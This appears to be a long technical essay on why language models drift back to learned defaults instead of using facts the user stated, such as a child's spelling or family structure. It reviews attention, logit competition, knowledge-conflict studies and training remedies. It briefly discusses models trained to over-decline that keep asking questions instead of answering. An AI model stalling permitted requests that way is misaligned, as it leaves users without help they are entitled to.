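An early position may also help a statement less when it contradicts what the model has learned. Tao and colleagues tested 20 topics, with false sentences in either the first or second half of the supplied text. All six models drew less on the text when the false half came first, by 1 to 10 percentage points.

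Veseli and colleagues also paired questions asking for a stated detail with questions requiring an inference from it. Llama 3.3 70B got 74% of the inferences right when it had found the detail and 35% when it had not. When models found the detail, its position had much less effect on whether they got the inference right. Position therefore seems to affect mainly whether a model finds a fact, which makes it a weaker explanation for errors in which the model can still recite the fact.

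### What attention weights can and cannot show

A low attention weight on the mention of Micheal's fathers does not prove that the model didn't use it. A head's output depends on the values as well as the weights, so a few tokens can dominate it if the others contribute almost nothing. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that diluting attention with more irrelevant tokens need not change the final prediction if a layer filters out their values.

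A high weight is equally ambiguous. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in most of the families of image-reading models it examined, sinks received 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output. In Gemma 4, a similar pattern of attention did affect the result. Sinks may also suppress information as well as absorb spare attention, since *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that their values tend to point in the opposite direction to those of meaningful tokens. If an evaluator adds up the attention on the whole first message, a sink at its first token could make up much of the total.

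*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) cast doubt on the idea that attention reveals a model's reasons. It showed that researchers could often shuffle the attention weights in earlier kinds of network, or replace them with very different ones, and get almost the same prediction. In Xiang's experiments, attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded, but only during a brief early phase of training. After training, attention sinks dominated the weights without carrying information specific to the prompt.

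Recorded attention weights are still useful for finding heads that might carry the fact, but an evaluator then has to change the attention and see whether the reply changes. With an open-weight model, the evaluator could start with 100 conversations in which the assistant recalled both fathers but wrote "his mum" in the note. The evaluator would rerun each one unchanged, with extra attention on the sentence about the fathers, and with the same extra attention on an unrelated sentence of equal length. If the errors disappeared only with extra attention on the sentence about the fathers, adjusting the model's attention would be a promising intervention.

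To show that the conversation had weakened the fact, the evaluator would also need to find that the relevant heads attended less to the sentence at turn 20 than at turn 1, and that restoring that attention to its turn-1 level was enough to correct the note. If correcting the note took a much larger boost, the fact may have been competing from the start with a strong learned association between children and mothers.

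## Competition between the stated fact and learned associations

Suppose the model has written the note to the teacher as far as "collected by his", and the next word could be "dad" or "mum". The user's sentence about two fathers makes "dad" more likely, while the many notes about schoolchildren in the training data make "mum" more likely. The model combines both influences into one score for each token, called a logit. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits.

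### How a small loss can flip an answer

Let *f* be the answer that fits the user's fact and *d* the default. Then:

log [P(*f*) ÷ P(*d*)] = *z*(*f*) − *z*(*d*) = *C* − *D*

- *z* is the logit of each answer once the user has stated the fact
- *D* is the default's lead without the fact, log [P(*d*) ÷ P(*f*)] in the no-fact control
- *C* is the support from the conversation, meaning how far stating the fact moves the balance towards *f*

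The equation holds by definition. The hypothesis is that *C* shrinks as the conversation continues while *D* stays roughly the same. In this invented example, *C* falls from 6 to 4 and the model has only two possible answers:

| Default's lead (*D*) | Default answer without the fact | Right answer when *C* = 6 | Right answer when *C* = 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
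| 3 | 95% | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 9 | 99.99% | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The stated fact loses the same amount of support in every row, but if the software always picks the likelier answer, only the third row changes from right to wrong. When the default is weaker, the fact remains the likelier answer despite the loss, and when the default is much stronger, the model is already wrong in its first reply.

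### Stored answers in longer texts

*Harnessing the Unseen* gives some evidence that the balance between stated facts and learned associations shifts as the context gets longer. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers built separate versions of a test called I-WhoQA, each with 300 questions that the model answered the same way however they were phrased. Mistral, for example, always answered that Wang Nan is a table tennis player. The researchers then supplied a passage that either agreed with the model's usual answer or conflicted with it, such as one about a speed skater also called Wang Nan, and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

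Both models did worse with the conflicting passages. As the text grew, the gap widened, reaching 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B, and the models more often gave their stored answer instead of the passage's. The speed skater is a better stand-in for an atypical fact than a false statement would be, because the passage truthfully describes a less famous person.

However, the gap could also grow because the model forgets the passage, which causes errors only when the passage conflicts with what it learned in training. The study did not test recall, so it cannot rule this out. It also used single prompts rather than conversations.

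The researchers also applied STRING, a technique that replaces the large distances between far-apart tokens with smaller ones that are more common in training. This improved answers the models had to find in the text but worsened answers they had to recall from training. Because the researchers altered the models directly, this is causal evidence that improving a model's use of a text can weaken its recall.

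### Word frequency matters less as text accumulates

A result about word frequency seems to point the other way. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured how strongly a word's overall frequency affects each prediction. A model's last step multiplies a list of numbers, *y*, by a matrix, *W*, to produce the logits. The researchers found a direction, *d*ₚ, that by itself gives each token roughly its frequency in ordinary text. They could then split the logits exactly into two parts:

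*Wy* = λ*Wd*ₚ + *Wy*꜀

The first part is the contribution of word frequency, and the second, *Wy*꜀, is everything else that the model draws from the context. In terms of probabilities, this means approximately:

P(word) ∝ (frequency of the word)^λ × (support from the context)

Frequency has its full effect when λ is 1 and none when λ is 0. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ dropped quickly as the text accumulated and then levelled off. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. When they switched to a different article after 100 or 200 tokens, λ jumped and then declined again. λ therefore depended on how much useful information the text contained, not only on its length.

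If each name is a single token, the difference in frequency adds λ × log(frequency of "Michael" ÷ frequency of "Micheal") to the default's lead. If "Michael" were 1,000 times as frequent as "Micheal", this would add about 3.5 when λ is 0.5 and about 0.7 when λ is 0.1.

This is compatible with the I-WhoQA result because the two studies measured different kinds of default. The overall frequency of "Michael" makes it more likely whatever the subject. The link between Wang Nan and table tennis matters only when the text mentions Wang Nan, so it belongs mostly to the context part of the equation, along with the passage that contradicts it. Similarly, a conversation about packed lunches and school forms could reduce the effect of word frequency while strengthening the association between schoolchildren and their mums.

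The jump at a change of article may also occur in conversations when the user changes topic. A test could check whether an assistant is most likely to write "Michael" just after the user moves from bus times to coat labels.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether word frequency causes errors. Reducing λ to 65% of its usual value cut the errors of Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems by 14.3%, while changes of the same size in a random direction only made the model worse. In one problem, the model had to divide cookies at a birthday party but left the host out of the count. The word "invited", which led to the right count, had a probability of 16% but ranked below a comma and the word "and". Reducing λ moved it to the top. The benefit may not be general, since the improvement was statistically significant in only two of nine models.

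### The task changes which source wins

Conflict also does more harm in some tasks than in others. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues gave six models passages that agreed with their beliefs, contradicted them plausibly, or contradicted them absurdly. For a model that believed a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was the planet's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party. The researchers used the same beliefs in several tasks, three of which have close parallels in the conversation about Micheal:

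| Task | Similar request about Micheal | Effect of a conflicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence from the passage | Copy his name from the first message | Little or none |
| Answer using only the passage | Say which parents can sign the form | All six models did worse; GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when the passage was absurd |
| Answer from memory and ignore the passage | Say what gluten-free flour usually contains | GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible passage and to 71.8% with an absurd one |

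GPT-5.2 therefore relied on its learned associations when it should have used the passage, and followed the passage when it should have relied on those associations. Averaging the two tasks would hide these opposite errors. The first row also suggests that a spelling test, which mostly requires copying, may underestimate how often a model reverts to its defaults on facts it has to interpret.

Plausibility had less effect than one might expect. Models were more likely to ignore an absurd passage when they were supposed to answer from memory, but showed no strong preference for plausible claims when they were supposed to use the passage. We therefore can't assume that a model will easily retain a believable fact, such as a boy having two fathers.

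Repeating the passage helped models use it, often as much as adding an explanation did. Fouilhé and colleagues found a larger effect in the Pythia models. When a false statement about a capital city appeared twice before the question, every size of Pythia gave the false answer 85–97% of the time.

The conflict can also affect the judge. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (kappa 0.79) than they agreed with each other (0.90). In one case, it rejected an answer that matched the answer key because the reply also repeated the passage's dangerous advice about toothache.

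### An older disagreement about stubbornness

Early studies differed on how often models give a learned answer when the text contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name and left the rest unchanged, and the models often gave the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* used fluent passages written to support a new answer, and the models usually gave the new one. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports that about 47% of answers came from memory in the earlier study and 96% came from the text in the later one. The results probably differ because a passage with only the name replaced still contains clues to the original answer.

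Fouilhé and colleagues compared a one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens in the same 31 models. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. A parent's passing remark is more like the single line, so the studies that used coherent passages probably overstate how receptive models would be to it.

Jeripity Venkata also tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, using page views on Wikipedia to estimate how well known each subject was. The model either saw a false sentence with the question or first gave its own answer and then saw the sentence in the next turn. These are the shares of replies that followed the false sentence:

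| Model | Obscure subject, sentence only | Well-known subject, sentence only | Obscure subject, after answering | Well-known subject, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

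For Claude and GPT-5.5, the subject's fame made little difference until the model had stated its own answer. This is another reason to include tests in which the user states the fact only after the model has written a first draft.

The earlier answer may not explain the whole difference in this comparison, because the second turn also told the model that a new source disagreed. A subject's popularity correlates with resistance but may not cause it, because famous and obscure subjects differ in other ways.

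The instruction had the largest effect. Every model followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The reminders that helped models respect preferences in PrefEval may have worked partly in this way.

### What happens inside the model

Besides attention, each layer of a model has a feed-forward network, which processes the information at each position separately. Feed-forward networks appear to store much of a model's knowledge. This suggests, but does not show, that attention supplies the user's fact while feed-forward networks supply the default.

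*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examined a related conflict in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 questions had an obvious one-word answer, and the prompt told the model not to use that word. The model used it anyway in 5% of replies when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. Stronger defaults were harder to override even in a short prompt, although individual questions varied widely around this trend.

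For the strongest defaults, the last feed-forward network added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit when the model broke the ban and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. These figures are correlational, because they come from dividing the final logit among the parts of the model without changing any of them. They also leave out the logits of other words, and raising every word's logit by the same amount would not change the probabilities.

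Rana then replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the state from a run without the ban. At the last layer, this raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.38 in cases where the ban had worked, so the late layers carry the ban's effect. But replacing the attention output of a single layer changed the probability by no more than 0.10. Rana did not replace the feed-forward outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that feed-forward networks caused the failures.

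Attention weights did not explain the failures either. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. In 27% of failures, the ban made the forbidden word more likely. This is another reason to give the model the correct spelling instead of telling it "don't write Michael".

Trinley and colleagues tested three influences on a model's choice of pronoun: the pronoun the story gives a person, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the person's occupation. They copied part of a model's internal state from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed in the way expected for each influence. In all six models they tested this way, they found parts that could change the answer for each influence. The stereotype was therefore still active in the model after the story had stated a different pronoun.

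They also fitted a formula that adds up a score for each influence, much like *C* and *D*. Its predicted probabilities closely matched those of ten models, with similarities from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. A good fit does not prove that a model computes this sum, and the formula sometimes fit just as well without one of its terms. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the stated pronoun left the similarity at 0.915, while removing both the most recent pronoun and the stereotype lowered it to 0.700.

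Disabling attention heads gave more direct evidence of competition. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling one head that copied the most recent pronoun raised accuracy on 50 stories from 46% to 90%. On another 50 stories, disabling 29 heads that linked the occupation to its pronoun lowered accuracy from 88% to 30%, while disabling 29 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. The model seemed to use the 29 linking heads for both the stated pronoun and the stereotype, so strengthening them could reinforce both.

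An attention head's effect can also change with the text. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) disabled individual heads in the small model Gemma 2B while asking about capital cities. Disabling one head raised the probability of the answer given in the text by 0.13 when the text was a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the text was a coherent false paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads showed this reversal.

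The effects of several heads were not additive. With the false paragraph, disabling the three most helpful heads raised the memorised answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. These results are causal, but they cover only one small model and one kind of fact. An evaluator who finds a head that seems to carry Micheal's spelling in one conversation should therefore check that it does the same in others.

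### Testing competition against dilution

Attention dilution could reduce the support for a fact, and a strong default could then turn that reduction into an error. To measure each contribution, an evaluator can vary the strength of the default at a fixed distance from the fact, and vary the distance at a fixed strength. This table shows what three explanations predict for the share of right answers, using defaults with a lead of 1 (weak) and 5 (strong):

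| Explanation | Weak default, near | Weak default, far | Strong default, near | Strong default, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The default competes, but support doesn't fade | 99% | 99% | 73% | 73% |
| The model loses the fact completely in 30% of distant cases | 99% | 78% | 99% | 70% |
| Support fades from 6 to 4 and competes with the default | 99% | 95% | 73% | 27% |

A difference between weak and strong defaults soon after the user states a fact is evidence of competition, since little text has come in between to dilute the fact. Similar losses for both much later in the conversation suggest that the model has lost the fact, which a recall probe can confirm. A much larger loss for strong defaults is consistent with the fact's influence weakening as the conversation goes on.

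That last pattern does not show that a strong default weakens the fact itself. In the third row, the log-odds fall by 2 for both defaults, although the percentages fall by 4 and 46 points. The evaluator should therefore calculate log-odds and repeat the no-fact control at both distances to measure *C* and *D* separately:

- If *C* falls equally for weak and strong defaults, the fact has lost support, possibly through dilution, and the default determines which answers flip.
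- If *C* stays level and *D* rises, the added text has strengthened the default.
- If *C* falls more for strong defaults, the learned association may be interfering with the model's use of the fact.

Existing results are evidence against distance being the only cause. Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between a false capital and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93% for Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points for the base version of Ministral 3 3B. In Pythia models, filler listing the true capitals of other countries generally shifted answers back towards the capital the model had memorized as the filler grew longer. In a separate test from the one that varied the filler, the researchers compared countries that appear often in text with countries that appear rarely.

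A crossed test needs facts that differ as little as possible except in the strength of their defaults. "Micheal" and "Steven" differ in spelling and probably in how the model tokenizes them. It may be better to keep the sentence about two fathers and change the request. Without the fact, one request for a note might produce "his mum" in 60% of runs and another in 99%. Any two requests also differ in other ways, so the evaluator would need many such pairs. Each pair would be tested at the same distances from the fact.

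## Training models to keep applying what the user said

Reminders and adjusted attention weights leave the model itself unchanged, so someone has to apply them in every conversation. Training could make a model rely more on what the user has said, but the training that turns a language model into an assistant can have the opposite effect.

Instruction fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make good answers to sample requests more probable. Many of these answers match the model's defaults. Suppose a training conversation opens with a user mentioning that her daughter lives with her mother and father, and ends with a note containing "her mum". The model can predict "mum" from its default, so the example does little to train it to use the first message.

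### How fine-tuning can weaken the use of context

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested three open-weight models repeatedly during instruction fine-tuning. The test questions came with passages or instructions that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. On questions about invented world events, Llama 2 7B's rate of answering from the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% early on, then gradually declined. Across the tests, its reliance on the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving meanwhile, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the decline.

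Two of the paper's examples suggest why this happens. In one passage, Emmy loved playing the violin, and in another, Einstein did. A model can get Emmy's instrument only from the passage, but it may already have memorized Einstein's. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them trains it to use the passage. Later, examples like Einstein's account for more of the remaining error, and the model can reduce that error by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer model.

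They also tried removing different kinds of training examples. Reliance on the context still fell when they kept only examples that came with a context, and even when they trained on reading-comprehension questions whose answers appeared word for word in the passage. It barely fell when they removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context. This filter is effectively a no-fact control for training data. However, the model trained on the smaller set did worse on standard benchmarks.

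Training examples that depend on information from the user may also be scarce. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that fine-tuned models became worse at using such information. They report in the 2024 version of the paper that examples depending on it were rare in all three training sets they examined. Marking those examples during training improved the models' performance on tasks that required the context.

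A later study, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested models before and after the next stage, preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The models summarised 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu 3 8B summarised the agreeing documents faithfully 6.3 percentage points more often than the contradicting ones. After preference training, the gap was 26.1 points. For the 70-billion-parameter version, it grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points.

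Many of the disputed claims were health myths or social stereotypes, which developers train models not to spread, and the gap was near zero on subjects where the models had no firm belief. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models treat a boy with two fathers, which is unusual but not false. Safety examples don't explain the whole effect, because in a separate run without them, supervised fine-tuning produced a gap of 8.7 points and preference training added another 11.5.

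### Examples that only the context can answer

One remedy is to train on counterfactual examples, in which the remembered answer is wrong and only the context gives the right one. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes 99,094 of these, built from SQuAD and TriviaQA, two established sets of questions with passages. Software finds the name, place, date or number in the passage that answers the question, then replaces it throughout with another of the same type from a bank of 76,953. The replacement becomes the right answer. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori rather than to Saint Bernadette.

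Automatic substitution also produces poor examples. One passage has a singer born in "Amritsar, Illinois" because the software replaced only "Chicago". In another published example, the right answer is supposed to be Sri Lanka, but the passage as printed still says the Maldives. Training on that example would reward a model for ignoring the text. The filters do not check that the original answer was removed. An audit of 200 examples checked this and found no failures, but all 200 came from SQuAD, and the Maldives example comes from TriviaQA.

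A substitution also creates a conflict only if the model knows the original answer, so a developer should first run the no-fact control.

Training examples about personal facts don't require false statements about the world. A developer could write one conversation about a boy and randomly spell his name Michael, Micheal or Mikael, so that only the user's message predicts the right spelling. No published training set appears to do this for long conversations.

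The simplest way to use such examples is supervised fine-tuning on the right answers. Preference training also uses the wrong ones. For each pair, direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method, minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*P*(*c*) ÷ *P*₀(*c*)) − log(*P*(*r*) ÷ *P*₀(*r*))])

- *c* is the chosen answer, such as a note that says "his dad", and *r* is the rejected one, which says "his mum"
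- *P* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and *P*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage
- β controls how strongly the loss responds to the change
- σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1

The DPO loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answer uses the stated fact and the rejected answer is the model's default, training directly raises the log-odds of the fact over the default.

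*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several methods on ConFiQA, a benchmark of questions about passages with altered facts. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the altered passage:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, simple questions | Llama 3.1 8B, several altered facts | Qwen3-8B, simple questions | Qwen3-8B, several altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only, no extra training | 49.0 | 22.5 | 64.2 | 50.2 |
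| A special prompt (KRE) | 74.7 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 59.1 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 67.7 | 63.9 | 50.1 |
| ParamMute | 73.2 | 60.9 | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| CANOE | 77.7 | 74.2 | 86.5 | 81.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.7 | 94.3 | 89.7 |

Context-DPO, which trains on preference pairs, raised Llama's score on simple questions by almost 28 points but did not improve Qwen's. A special prompt, without any training, helped Llama almost as much on those questions, but it cut Llama's score on another benchmark, FaithEval, from 53.1% to 12.1%.

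ProbeRAG, the paper's own method, did best. It splits the passage into single statements, discards those that don't resemble the question, and uses a small classifier to detect which of the rest conflict with the model's stored knowledge. It then tags the conflicting statements and fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty for attending too little to them. The scores don't show how much of the gain comes from training attention, because the method also filters and tags the text. Each test was a single question about a passage, so the results don't show whether the benefit would last through twenty turns of conversation.

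### Shortcuts and lost knowledge

A model trained on counterfactual examples may learn to follow the context even when it shouldn't. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied questions that require both a new premise and stored knowledge. For example, if Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The model has to accept that Paris is in Italy and still remember that the tower is in Paris.

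One study trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with counterfactual premises. The models quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise named. This shortcut fails when the premise is irrelevant. For example, if the question supposes that New York is in Canada and then asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the shortcut gives "Canada". The models never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the training examples. They learned a different new task perfectly, so general forgetting does not explain the failure. Adding the counterfactual examples during pretraining brought accuracy on all three kinds of question close to 100%, but developers can't easily do that with a finished model.

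The same study fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples about causes and effects. Accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise added something new. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy started near the 50% guessing rate and improved only marginally. Fine-tuning also made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate when the premise was irrelevant.

Goyal and colleagues added counterfactual questions, equal to 10% of the original data, to a fine-tuning set. This helped the model with altered biographies, which resembled the added questions, but not with giving an unusual ending to a famous quotation. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions, whose passages agree with the facts, fell from 76% to 62%. An assistant with the same fault might spell "Micheal" correctly more often but make more mistakes with users named "Michael". *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports a similar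 trade-off, in which training with supplied information made models rely more on that information and less on their stored knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about which answer to reward. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model on questions from ConFiQA too, but to resist wrong passages. With equal numbers of correct and wrong passages in training, its method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13.5% to 43.9% when the passage was wrong and from 65.7% to 75.1% when it was correct. Standard reinforcement learning reached 26.9% and 77.6%, so the paper's method was 17 points more accurate on wrong passages but 2.5 points less accurate on correct ones.

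Both aims are reasonable, because a model should doubt a web page that gives the wrong capital of France and believe a parent about the spelling of their child's name. To teach this difference, training data has to vary who makes the statement and what it is about, not only whether it contradicts the model's memory.

### Three stages of training in *StateWise*

*StateWise* comes closer to the problem of long conversations, because it trains models to follow constraints that the user adds, changes and withdraws over four to eight turns. The constraints are all format rules that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or staying under 80 words, rather than personal facts. When given no constraints, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied each type of rule except one less than 5% of the time, so the rules nearly always conflicted with its default. This makes the model's 23-point fall in persistence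 over eight turns more relevant to reversion, though the model can break a rule without returning to its default.

Asking the untrained model to list the current rules before each reply made matters worse. Average persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587, and only 0.3% of the lists were correct. The researchers therefore trained the model in three stages:

1. In the first stage, the model learns to follow single instructions, to list the active and withdrawn rules in a conversation, and to write a reply when given a correct list.
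2. It then writes its own lists and replies for new conversations. The training program keeps a turn only if the list is exactly right and the reply follows every active rule and no withdrawn one, and trains the model on the turns it keeps.
3. The last stage is DPO on 931 pairs of the model's own replies. In about 70% of pairs, the rejected reply follows a withdrawn rule. In the rest, it breaks an active one.

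After the second stage, Llama wrote a perfect list in 92% of turns with familiar types of rule. But the rate at which it followed withdrawn rules, an error called relapse, rose from 0.110 before training to 0.258. The model could record that a rule no longer applied and then follow it anyway. Training on selected good replies showed the model what to do but didn't penalise relapses. Qwen2.5-7B had a higher relapse rate than Llama before training, and supervised training hardly changed it.

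These are Llama's results on a test in which 6 of the 18 types of rule were new, alongside its scores on two public benchmarks. IFEval tests single instructions, and Multi-IF adds instructions over three turns without withdrawing any:

| Version | Persistence | Relapse | Conversations with no error | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.799 | 0.130 | 0.290 | 0.725 | 0.400 |
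| Original model with a ledger of current rules | 0.877 | 0.148 | 0.390 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 0.853 | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.667 | 0.351 |
| After stage 3 | 0.834 | 0.094 | 0.370 | 0.660 | 0.336 |
| Halfway between the original and stage 3 | 0.885 | 0.152 | 0.413 | 0.706 | 0.407 |

The third stage took 17 minutes and cut relapse by 8 to 22 percentage points compared with the second, depending on the model and test. Two further experiments show that this reduction came from the content of the pairs. Randomly swapping the chosen and rejected replies in half of the pairs removed the benefit. Training only on pairs about active rules raised persistence but also relapse. Training an assistant to keep applying a user's facts could similarly make it apply outdated ones.

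The full method improved persistence, the more relevant measure for reversion, by only 3.5 points. A ledger that repeats the current rules to the untrained model at every turn, much as Structured State Anchoring does, improved it by 7.8 points. The ledger had an unfair advantage because it came from the test's own record of every change, whereas software in real use would have to work out the rules from the conversation. A second ledger that also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading raised relapse to 0.380.

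Persistence still declined over turns after training. The paper reports that training raised persistence by 4 to 9 points at every depth, which would leave most of the original 23-point drop in place. Part of the benefit may have come from the list the model wrote before each reply, which repeated the rules in recent text. Without the list, the stage 2 model completed 24.0% of conversations error-free, fewer than the original model.

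The model's lower scores on IFEval and Multi-IF show that it became worse at following instructions unlike those in its training. Averaging its weights with the original model's removed most of this loss and gave the best persistence in the table, but relapse returned to about the original model's level. Mixing general instructions into the training data might have reduced the loss while keeping the gain from training, but the researchers did not try it.

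### Reinforcement learning needs some early successes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a program rewards the good attempts. A common method, GRPO, takes a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no training signal.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) examined how reinforcement learning affects a learned default. They trained small models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. When the models already switched fairly often, reinforcement learning increased the hammer's share from 56% to 77%. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 training decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and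 the models became even less likely to choose the hammer.

They could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups containing at least one successful switch:

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*]

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt makes the switch and succeeds, *N* is the number of attempts in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. With about 35 such groups, a run had a 50% chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times the usual training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed out of reach.

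The calculation roughly shows which personal facts a model could easily learn to apply. If an assistant writes "Micheal" correctly in 74% of attempts, about 70% of groups of four attempts contain both a success and a failure. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, training would need almost 8,800 groups for about 35 to contain a success. The threshold of 35 comes from tiny models in an artificial game and changes with the training method, so it would not carry over exactly. Training is still likely to help least where the default is strongest, unless the developer adds prompts or examples that produce some correct answers.

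In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to whole conversations. Their method, RLAAR, gives the model a mathematics or programming problem in pieces, as Laban and colleagues did in their test. The model's own replies stay in the conversation, so it has to cope with its earlier mistakes. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end for a correct answer. Some conversations leave out necessary details, and the model then earns the reward by saying that it can't answer yet. Training starts with complete problems and moves on to two, three and eventually five pieces as the model improves, because the model would rarely succeed if it started with long conversations.

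The main measure was accuracy when the problem arrived in pieces, as a share of accuracy when all the pieces came in one message. For Qwen3-8B, this rose from 62.6% to 75.1% on average, and the share of unanswerable problems the model recognised rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Accuracy on database queries whose details arrived gradually rose from 46.1% to 63.2%, although the training data contained no database queries. Fine-tuning on answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed the main measure.

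Training a model too heavily on declining to answer hurt its performance. A smaller model scored 71.9% on the main measure when a tenth of its training conversations were unanswerable, but only 27.4% when half were. An assistant trained that way might keep asking who Micheal's parents are instead of answering.

Whether declining is better than giving a wrong answer also depends on the request. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gives a wrong answer a higher reward than no answer when the passage contains the answer. That would be a poor rule for planning a dinner menu, where asking about rice again is safer than including it.

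RLAAR mainly addresses answers given too early. This could help when a parent asks for an invitation before mentioning the two fathers. It is less clearly relevant when the parent mentions them in the first message. The study also did not test details that conflicted with a default.

*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats obedience to the system prompt as a minimum requirement and scores it separately from usefulness. If average obedience falls below a set level, training gives it more weight, and once it recovers, usefulness counts for more again. Half of the examples contained a conflict between the system prompt and the user's request. The other half did not, which discouraged the model from becoming too cautious. The trained models attended more to the system prompt, but this doesn't show that attention caused the improvement. The same approach could treat respect for a user's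 stated facts as the minimum requirement.

### What a fair test of a fix needs

A test of any of these methods should include types of fact that the model did not see in training. In *StateWise*, training increased the share of error-free conversations over the original model by 28 points on familiar types of rule, but by 8 points on the set that included new types. If a developer trains on names and diets, the test should include family structures, not just new spellings.

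The test conversations should also be longer than those in training. A model trained on conversations of up to eight turns could learn to look for facts only that far back, so the evaluator should test it at 20 and 50 turns and plot a new drift curve.

These invented results show why a single score would be misleading. The developer has trained the assistant on conversations of up to 20 turns about unusual names and diets:

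| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual names and diets, turn 20 | 74% | 93% |
| Typical twins of those conversations, turn 20 | 94% | 90% |
| Unusual family structures, turn 20 | 74% | 77% |
| Unusual names and diets, turn 50 | 66% | 72% |
| Requests where the stated fact should not matter | 90% | 71% |
| Facts that the user has changed | 92% | 80% |
| General knowledge questions | 88% | 84% |

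The first row makes the training look more successful than it was. The typical twins show that part of the narrower gap comes from worse results for ordinary families, and results on the new types of fact improved by only three points. The assistant also applies facts where they don't belong and keeps using some that the user has changed. General knowledge needs a separate test because an assistant often relies on it to apply a stated fact, as with rice and gluten-free flour.

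The evaluator should compare the trained model with the original model given a plain reminder, since a reminder takes fewer resources than training and is easier to remove if it causes harm. The evaluator should also repeat the training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped at random, as *StateWise* did. If that version improves just as much, the gain came from extra practice with the test's format, not from learning to prefer the user's fact over the default.
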